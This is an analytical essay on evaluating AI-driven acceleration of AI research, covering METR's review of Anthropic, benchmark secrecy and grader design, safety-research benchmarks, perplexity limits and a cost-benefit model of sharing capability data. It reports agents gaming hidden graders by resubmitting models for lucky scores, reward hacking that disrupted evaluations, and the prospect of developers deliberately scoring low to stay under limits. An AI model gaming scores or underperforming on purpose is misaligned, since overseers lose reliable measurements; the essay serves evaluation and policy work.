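In METR's main analysis, the index of Anthropic's progress has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score.

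The way the index is built matters more. To put different tests on one scale, analysts have to assume how difficulty varies among the tasks. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test is a large gain in capability if the last tasks are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. METR tried several such assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

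The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An index can change because developers prepare for its tests differently, even if the models' usefulness for research stays the same.

The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 20% slower than normal, 1.9 times that pace is only about 1.5 times the normal pace. Progress across the industry also changed during the baseline period. In Epoch AI's analysis of data since 2023, the best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other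 curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

A one-off jump was also a serious possibility at Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, recalls that the company's technical reports had suggested Mythos Preview was a single exceptional model. A jump raises the trend line once without changing its slope, whereas a lasting acceleration puts each later model further above the old trend. Anthropic's released models fit a jump fairly well. METR could add unreleased models, dated by when most employees got access to them, and these made a lasting change look more likely. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

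METR's overall judgement that the pace has roughly doubled therefore depends on more than the index. Most of the team shared this judgement, but they would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR is unsure how closely progress on these matches progress in messier work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

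METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, then without AI's help it would improve them only 1.2 times as fast. METR is much less certain about AI's share than about the acceleration itself.

The investigators could confidently rule out one other cause, growth in the computing power used for training, which Lorica reports was too slow to explain the change. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when progress began to speed up, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The main cause can change while the overall pace stays the same. For example, a new training method might double the pace and then run out of easy gains just as AI agents become good enough to make up the difference.

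Interviews suggested how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. They also told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although they saw "signs of life". Cotra points out that Anthropic's redactions hide METR's other reasons for the 80% figure.

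Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up good ideas sooner, so after several months the uplift needed from AI might be about tenfold. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12 times on average.

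The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and Anthropic thought its fourfold figure in March was too high. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't show this. It is more useful as a check that could count against the 80% figure, since AI could hardly be the main cause if researchers were really getting only twice as much done.

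Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure gives AI too much credit. Computing for experiments is separate from the training computing that METR ruled out, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Under Greenblatt's weights, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and computing makes it four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the fourfold gain and computing 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI came from both together, AI's share would be 44%. Tadepalli also estimates that it is below half.

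Anthropic could certainly have afforded more computing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But computing for experiments can explain an acceleration only if that computing has grown faster than it used to, and outsiders don't have the figures to check this.

Part of the dispute is about whether to count AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction matters because a company can give its researchers a better model within days but may wait months or years for chips. If much of the acceleration came from chips, a chip shortage would slow it, and limits on research computing, which Tadepalli favours, would have more effect.

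Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of the recent progress may have come from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve for a given amount of effort. He argues that even someone who doubts AI's role should therefore revise their views, because either AI is adding more research labour than they thought or a given amount of research produces more progress than they thought. Both make the feedback stronger. This argument works well against someone who credits reinforcement learning, but less well against someone who credits hiring or chips, because extra people and computing can speed up research without strengthening the feedback.

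Together, these objections suggest that 80% is in the upper part of a wide range, but they don't make AI's contribution small. Even if AI's share is only 44%, a doubled pace means that AI alone has made progress more than 1.4 times as fast, above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had predicted for the year.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that METR saw but could not describe.

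Outsiders can test part of the claim about pace by running public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, comparing the results with Epoch AI's own index, and trying different assumptions about difficulty. But they can't test the unreleased models, which are the main public reason to think the acceleration will last.

They can check almost nothing about the cause. Someone who thinks that AI's share is 40% has no evidence to show that METR is wrong, and METR has none that it can publish in reply. The same is true of METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight. Anthropic's redactions therefore hinder checks on feedback much more than checks on pace.

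According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is convincing for details of techniques and bottlenecks, but weaker for broad figures such as AI's approximate share of research spending, which would help economists estimate feedback strength without revealing any technique.

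Publishing everything might not end the disagreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. But this ambiguity is also a reason for more people to see the evidence, because the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets it, and here one small team did so for everyone else.

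METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold in its review of the company's Risk Report, which is some evidence that METR is independent. But Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it may not mind an independent finding that it is improving its models twice as fast as before, which could appeal to investors.

Later models will provide a better test of whether the acceleration is real and lasting. If it is, the models that Anthropic releases over the next year should keep improving at about twice the old rate on tests that outsiders run themselves, but if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, improvement should slow to its old rate. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run will make the result harder to interpret, and the result will come too late for anyone who has to decide now.

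## Design and publication choices that change the balance

People who build benchmarks, surveys and trials must decide what to release and to whom, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. These choices strongly affect how much a measurement speeds up AI research, because a developer can train only on tasks it has access to and tune a system only against a score it can check often.

### Public, held-out and refreshed tasks

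If an evaluator publishes every task, other researchers can find broken tasks, reproduce the scores and measure human performance for comparison. Developers can also train on the tasks, which helps them improve their models and makes the scores unreliable. A held-out test avoids both problems, though a developer that can submit models without limit can still tune them to raise the score without seeing the tasks. RSI Bench hides only the final test from the AI agent. This protects the score, but a developer that obtains the rest of the task can still practise on it.

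In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, slides from the grant programme behind Cotra's 2023 survey, the presenter notes that withholding a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk, but thinks the benefits of most benchmarks outweigh the acceleration anyway. The programme also wanted scores to rise gradually, for example through partial credit. That makes progress easier to follow but also makes a public test more useful for training. If an agent fails a ten-step project at the eighth step, a pass-or-fail grader gives it nothing to learn from, while partial credit rewards the seven steps it got right. An evaluator who gives partial credit therefore has more reason to keep the grader private.

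Refreshing the tasks keeps a test useful for longer but takes more expert time each round. The evaluator can then publish the old tasks so that outsiders can check them. The best time to publish them is after the leading models pass them reliably and can no longer learn from them, though weaker developers would still benefit.

One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion of *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* is to test AI on unsolved problems, as some mathematics benchmarks already do, so that there are no answers to leak. This works well in mathematics, but in AI research a solution could be a better way to train AI, in which case the test itself would cause the acceleration that the evaluator wanted to avoid.

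### How much of a private test to reveal

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models the choice as a game. An evaluator cares about many skills but has tasks for only some of them, and a developer trains for whatever raises its score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead picks one task at random from a private set after the developer submits its model, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks the set might contain, which may include skills the evaluator has no tasks for.

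A score from one task is very noisy. Averaging over k tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks that a model passes half the time, σ is 0.5, so the typical error is 50 percentage points with one task and 10 points with 25 tasks.

Using more tasks per round also shows the developer more, since in this game the developer sees each round's tasks afterwards. If each round uses k of N possible tasks, the most the developer can gain by specialising after t rounds is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and 20 used per round, that fraction is 20% after five rounds and 50% after twenty.

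The evaluator can counter the leak by finding skills that the test neglects and shifting some of its weight towards them each round. Truong and colleagues call this correction. If the evaluator shifts a fraction ρ of the weight each round, what the developer learned earlier gradually goes out of date. In the long run, the cost of using k tasks is:

cost = σ²/k + k/(ρN + k)

The first term is the noise and the second is the leakage. With 400 possible tasks, a σ of 0.5 and 10% correction per round, their sum is lowest at three or four tasks. Doubling the correction to 20% raises the best number to about five. These numbers are small because the formula gives equal weight to a unit of noise and a unit of leakage. An evaluator deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold would accept more leakage for a steadier score.

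Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation. They took the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and extracted eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of a pool of 400 questions, and those 90 involved four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

When the evaluator published its questions, the developer fell short of the best overall result however many it published. When the evaluator chose at random from a private set, a developer that knew about most of the skills came close to the best result. Over 200 rounds without correction, the developer kept specialising, and did so faster when it saw more questions per round. With correction, the specialisation peaked and then declined. The worst combination was revealing many questions and rarely changing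 them, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

No real developer took part, and exam questions are much easier to replace than research tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that adding tasks is often the hard part. HELM, a large public collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

The bigger difficulty in applying this to AI research is that Truong and colleagues want developers to improve broadly, whereas someone worried about acceleration might prefer them to waste their effort on a narrow test. A random private test gives a trustworthy score partly because the best way to raise it is to get better at research in general. But AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to do that, so a private test adds little incentive. It also keeps the tasks from developers, so it is still the better choice. If companies start competing for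 the highest score, though, keeping the tasks secret won't prevent the acceleration.

### What secrecy costs in trust

Outsiders can't check a test that is kept private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about this access. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open. Epoch AI was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI would not see.

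Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it hadn't. Epoch AI had kept the problems secret from everyone except OpenAI, which had the most to gain from seeing them. The same arrangement would be worse for a benchmark of AI research, because the sponsor would get training material for the skill that the evaluator worries about, and the public couldn't check the score.

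Truong and colleagues also warn that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. An evaluator can limit this by disclosing from the start who funds it and who has access, withholding some tasks from all developers, and letting an independent reviewer inspect a sample of the tasks. Even then, testing a model on the developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer, so the evaluator needs either an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep them or a copy of the model to run elsewhere.

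### Graders and agent software

Adding an automatic grader to a task description can turn it into a training environment. An evaluator could therefore withhold the graders but publish the descriptions, so that readers can judge how realistic the tasks are. Outsiders then couldn't look for flaws in the grading, so the evaluator should pay a few of them to attack the graders in confidence.

Each use of a hidden grader still reveals some information about the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to make small AI models safer. The agents submitted each trained model to a separate evaluator and saw the scores but never the test questions. Even so, 39 of their 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, which was the only kind of cheating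 that got an attempt into the top three.

If chance typically moves a score by two points, the best score from ten identical submissions will be about three points too high on average. An evaluator can prevent most of this inflation by limiting the number of submissions or by rounding scores so that small differences don't show.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to release the software that lets a model work as a research agent. Some safety researchers have released theirs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the code from Anthropic's April experiment alongside *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released, alongside *A3*, an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures.

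Such software can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues had five agents share their results on a forum. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of one safety gap, down from 23.3%. Without a preliminary literature review, they closed 20.7%, down from 29.4%. The researchers tested each change only once, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that good software can account for more than a quarter of an agent's gains.

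An evaluator who tests a model with poor software will understate what the model can do, so the best approach is to build good software and keep it private by default. Keeping it private protects complicated techniques better than simple ones, since anyone who reads that a shared forum helps can build one in an afternoon.

### Transcripts, scores and thresholds

Full transcripts are the best evidence of how an agent got its score, including whether it cheated. But publishing thousands of successful transcripts from a leading model would help weaker developers catch up, since they could train on the transcripts as Cai and colleagues did with GPT-5's attempts. Short excerpts are much safer. Chen and colleagues published the number of cheating attempts with brief quotations from the agents' reasoning, such as one agent's description of resubmitting as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".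 An evaluator could do the same and give an independent reader access to the full transcripts.

How precise a score should be depends on how often developers can get it. An exact score published once for each new model gives a developer little guidance, but a developer who can get exact scores automatically a hundred times a day could use them to run an automated search for improvements. Rounding is therefore much more useful in a private testing service than in a public report, where it mostly makes the result harder to use.

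A yes-or-no answer on whether a threshold has been crossed reveals the least, and it can easily mislead when the true figure is close to the threshold, as Anthropic's was in August. Anthropic could have published its estimated probability of having crossed the threshold. An estimate of 40%, for example, would have revealed no technique, and a government prepared to act at 30% would have known to act. Ranges such as METR's 1.3 to 3 are also useful, because readers can apply their own thresholds.

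Evaluators can also delay publication. If a report reveals a technique that competitors would otherwise discover in six months, publishing immediately saves them up to six months, while waiting three months saves them up to three. But capability results quickly become obsolete, as with METR's review of the August Risk Report. Evaluators should therefore delay publishing the details of techniques, but immediately send the overall result to whoever has to act on it.

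### Who should see company data

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some metrics only with outside auditors or key government officials when the metrics are commercially sensitive or could invade someone's privacy. They consider incidents, high-stakes decisions and two financial metrics promising for confidential reporting to governments. The financial metrics are how a company divides its computing power and what share of its research spending goes to computing. Cunningham and colleagues need both, among other figures, to estimate feedback strength.

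A government could publish industry-wide totals from these reports, but when only a few companies matter, a total can hide an outlier. Suppose four companies have equal research budgets, and three spend 10% of theirs on running AI while the fourth spends 50%. The industry figure is 20%, which looks unremarkable, yet on the more favourable assumption in the economists' accounting method, the fourth company is at about the level where feedback could sustain an acceleration. Totals also protect secrets poorly when there are few companies. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

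Governments should collect each company's figures separately, and could publish the total and whether any company had passed an agreed level. People might guess which company it was, but they would not learn how it reached that level.

Auditors are better placed to interpret the figures, since even METR's experienced team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic. But they can't order a company to slow down, and they depend on companies for access. That access may grow, as the page for Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) includes an announcement of a pilot towards "embedded evaluations" with OpenAI. It would make sense for auditors to check the records and for governments to receive the full findings. Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence from the public, but a company need not have the same power over what a government sees.

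### Tests of safety research

Hill-climbing might do good if the test measures safety research, because faster safety research could help keep faster AI development under control. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures one part of this work, judging which research proposals are worth pursuing.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 safety proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree with the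 benchmark's answers on these pairs 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because the luckiest of 19 models would probably have scored about 60% even if all of them had been guessing. But Fable 5 may have had some skill, since it scored only 48% when it reasoned less, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

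Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. A developer who fixed this habit could raise Fable 5's overall score to about 69% without otherwise improving its judgement of research.

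The researchers may also have answered too quickly. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong post calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A model trained to match these answers might learn the quick impressions of ten people. Baig and colleagues share the benchmark with safety researchers who request it, and recommend it as a held-out test for methods that aim to improve a model's judgement. This is sensible because 92 pairs are too few for both training and a reliable test.

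The study by Chen and colleagues is much stronger evidence that hill-climbing can help safety. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying each on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

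In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best method improved a held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains did not carry over when agents worked on only one benchmark, which is a good reason to build several tests of the same failure. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the people.

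The comparison favours the agents, since the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The check on general abilities was also loose. It would have missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, and instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, in several cases by around ten points. And the agents worked only on failures that someone already knew how to measure. Even so, they cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so they could be very useful wherever good safety tests exist.

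### Whether the skill carries over to capabilities

A model that gets better at choosing safety experiments may also get better at choosing other experiments. *Tastybench*, a LessWrong post on measuring this skill, argues that good research judgement makes computing power more productive, because the model picks the right experiments to run. If better judgement raises the share of useful experiments from one in ten to two in ten, a company gets twice as many useful results from the same chips.

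*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests something very close to what TASTE tests, using 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. Someone training a model on safety researchers' preferences could run it on SoundnessBench before and after the training. If its score rose there as well, the training had probably improved its judgement of AI research in general. This would be an easy way to estimate the acceleration harm before publishing the training data or method.

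The agents in Chen and colleagues' study are easier to repurpose. They read the literature, write a training method, run it and learn from the score, and a company could give them a mathematics benchmark instead of a deception benchmark. In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Trained on that data, the early version scored 65% on safety, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Nothing about using a weaker model to improve a stronger one in this way is specific to safety.

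Developers already have plenty of capability benchmarks and automated loops that use them. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on it is harder to get. A new benchmark for deception supplies some of that missing feedback and probably does little for capabilities, whereas better agent software helps both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers should therefore be much more willing to share tests of safety failures than to share the agents that work on them. They should also hold some tests back, because once a developer has trained against every test of deception, a good score no longer shows that its model is honest.

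### Perplexity as a limit on development

A measurement can also steer development when a company agrees to keep a number within a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pre-training results on 22 November and proposed comparing developers by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

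Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on a level of perplexity, together with other measurements, and would not go beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At that level, a model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

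Davidson's objection to limits on computing power applies less to a limit on perplexity, because better pre-training algorithms lower a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Publishing perplexity also gives developers no new target, since lowering it is already the goal of pre-training.

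Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything after pre-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. If the scores are on the Epoch index, 22 points is about what a thirtyfold increase in training compute would have added.

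In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies that could not improve pre-training would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move faster once the limit rose.

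Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under the limit. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to those companies, especially once a limit is in place. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when developers could still improve pre-training, and a limit would lead them to put more effort into other ways of improving models.

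Companies could also comply with the limit while building models more capable than it is meant to allow. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be well within the limit. They think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and that it could be part of a better arrangement.

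Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its perplexity per token is lower. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same text. That text would have to be secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

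Outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's curve. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

Adding a limit on the finished model's capabilities would close the largest loophole, but it would also give companies a reason to score low on tests, even though high scores can help them impress investors. A company that wants to stay below the limit could lower its score by testing its model with poor software or too little computing power. Independent evaluators would then have to run the tests themselves, with agent software good enough to show what the model can do.

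## Weighing the costs and benefits of each approach

Careful design reduces acceleration harm but rarely removes it. An evaluator must still decide whether the knowledge is worth the faster progress it might cause, and whether the same people could do something more useful. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation where METR began, roughly quantified the tradeoff between knowledge and speed.

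### Christiano's argument for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that people who test AI agents should publish more of what they learn. He meant the tasks, the software for running them, the results, and frank descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He would even publish small improvements in agent design if evaluators couldn't easily separate them from the results. METR, then called ARC Evals, had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually be much more open. His argument has five main premises:

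- **Knowing what AI can do reduces risk.** Developers who underestimate their models spend too little on security and trust safeguards that may not work. Governments respond largely to capabilities they know about. Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk "by tens of percent".
- **Sharing this knowledge speeds up AI only a little.** People who build language models already have a good feel for them, so publication mostly informs outsiders. The keenest developers were already short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would add less and less. Many ideas also appear anyway. Several people independently found that GPT-3 did better when it reasoned in writing, all within two months of its release.
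- **Faster progress now means slower progress later.** If companies spend billions on larger language models and only millions on agents, cheap improvements to agents pile up until someone makes them all quickly. Making some of them early leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that each day gained by improving agents would give back half a day, and he found anything from zero to 0.9 reasonable.
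- **Later days are worth more.** Safety researchers will have more relevant systems to study, and governments will be paying more attention. He guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful would be worth about two days in 2023, and often more.
- **Agents are a fairly safe kind of AI.** An agent of the 2023 kind works through steps that people can read and would probably approve of. For a given level of ability, Christiano preferred to rely more on such agents and less on larger models.

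He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were five to ten times the costs of acceleration. His estimate didn't depend on agents being safer.

### The cost of a day

Christiano's guesses about returned days and later days fit into a short formula:

time cost = a(1 − rv)

Here a is the number of days gained now, r is the share of them that comes back later, and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one. The answer is in present days. For one day gained (a = 1), the cost is:

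| Share returned (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At Christiano's central guesses (r = 0.5 and v = 2), the net loss is zero because the half day regained counts double. At the top of his range, speeding up agents would gain useful time. He still expected more investment in AI to do some harm, so he can't have taken the central guesses as exact.

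The share returned, r, is negative when acceleration compounds, meaning that a day gained now leads to further gains. Suppose a small improvement in AI's research skill saves a day immediately and then makes all research 0.1% faster for the next 200 days. The speedup saves another 0.2 days, so r is −0.2. When r is negative, placing a high value on later days makes the harm worse, because the extra days lost are the valuable ones.

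Christiano allowed for this in a footnote. He pointed out that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, because moving everything forward by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He expected r to be above zero for poorly funded work and below zero for well-funded work.

His margin of five to ten is quite sensitive to this number. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin assumed a cost of 0.2 present days for each day gained, the result of r = 0.4 and v = 2. If the true r for an RSI evaluation is −0.2 and nothing else changes, the cost is seven times as high. The benefits would then be only 0.7 to 1.4 times the costs, and sharing might do more harm than good.

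### Which premises still hold

The premise about neglected agents has weakened most. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that generates training data for AI companies at $10 billion and says the companies buy training environments by the thousands. That figure comes from a blog post and covers much more than AI research, but even a tenth of it would be far from neglect. By Christiano's reasoning, heavy investment pushes r towards zero or below.

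Progress in AI research skill is also unusual because it speeds up most other kinds of progress. According to Cotra, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, which recovers some of the lost days, but better models also speed up researchers more, which loses further days. She considers it a reasonable default that researchers will keep getting faster as models improve. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so an evaluator can't calculate the harm of an RSI evaluation precisely without already knowing much of what the evaluation is meant to find out.

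Later events have also weakened the claim that agents are safe. In 2023 Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Agents now hack rewards often enough to disrupt evaluations, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also use reinforcement learning to train agents on whole tasks, so the agents no longer consist of separate steps that people designed.

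In 2023 Christiano also believed that progress came mainly from larger models and better efficiency, and that researchers' detailed knowledge of what models could do mattered little. This is much less true now that companies train on graded tasks, so tasks and the software for running them, which he wanted evaluators to share, are probably the riskiest things for an RSI evaluator to publish. Results are still fairly safe.

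The claim that outsiders learn more than insiders is better supported. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single jump in progress, but its staff could also see the internal models. Outsiders would therefore gain most from information about what happens inside companies, which a benchmark of released models can't provide.

Some evidence also suggests that knowledge about capabilities changes what people do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives faster AI progress since roughly the summer as its first reason for wanting to slow down. But Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and didn't need a public benchmark to learn this.

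A benchmark can even leave readers less prepared. In December 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng relayed a Wired story about RSI Bench under a headline that said Amodei's warning might be premature. Less than a month earlier, METR had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The benchmark doesn't contradict that finding, because it tests AI working alone. But an official who saw only the headline would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

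If later days are worth more, those days may already have arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right, a day lost now is one of the valuable ones, and there is little time left to regain it. This does not show that he has changed his mind about publishing results. People are unlikely to support a pause unless they know how capable AI has become.

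### How many days are at stake

The formula gives the harm of each day gained, so the total harm also depends on how many days a measurement gains. For a sense of scale, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed by waiting before using each new frontier model for AI research. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

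If holding back every new frontier model for two weeks moves the date by only about five weeks, one more benchmark probably moves it by less than a day. The model behind this estimate could be wrong, and a benchmark that revealed an important training method could matter much more. But for most measurements, both the acceleration harm and the benefits are likely to be small, so it matters what else the evaluators could have done.

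### What the 2023 survey can settle

Cotra surveyed safety experts in 2023 to check that she wasn't about to act against the judgement of most informed people. When many people could each take a risky step, the most optimistic one may take it even if nearly everyone else thinks it's harmful. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Of the 30 people who replied to Cotra's survey, 25 were in favour, 11 of them firmly. Those 25 would be a majority of the 47 people she asked even if all 17 who didn't reply were opposed. The respondents were less sure than these totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn. Christiano, who is married to Cotra, was one of the 30, so the survey and his essay aren't entirely independent evidence.

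Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic published answer, though he was one of four people who had no idea either way. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and make people feel safer than they were. He also doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to a dangerous result, and would have preferred that effort go into hard limits on capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have since partly addressed his objections by each proposing ways to limit the pace of development, and both proposals would need measurements. But when Anthropic reached its own threshold for AI research, no rule required it to stop.

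Oliver Habryka, who was wary of grants for anything like a $5 million training run, was more confident that slowing AI down is good. He wasn't convinced that people now are better placed to handle very powerful AI than people later would be. Someone with his views would put little weight on the benefits of using up improvements early.

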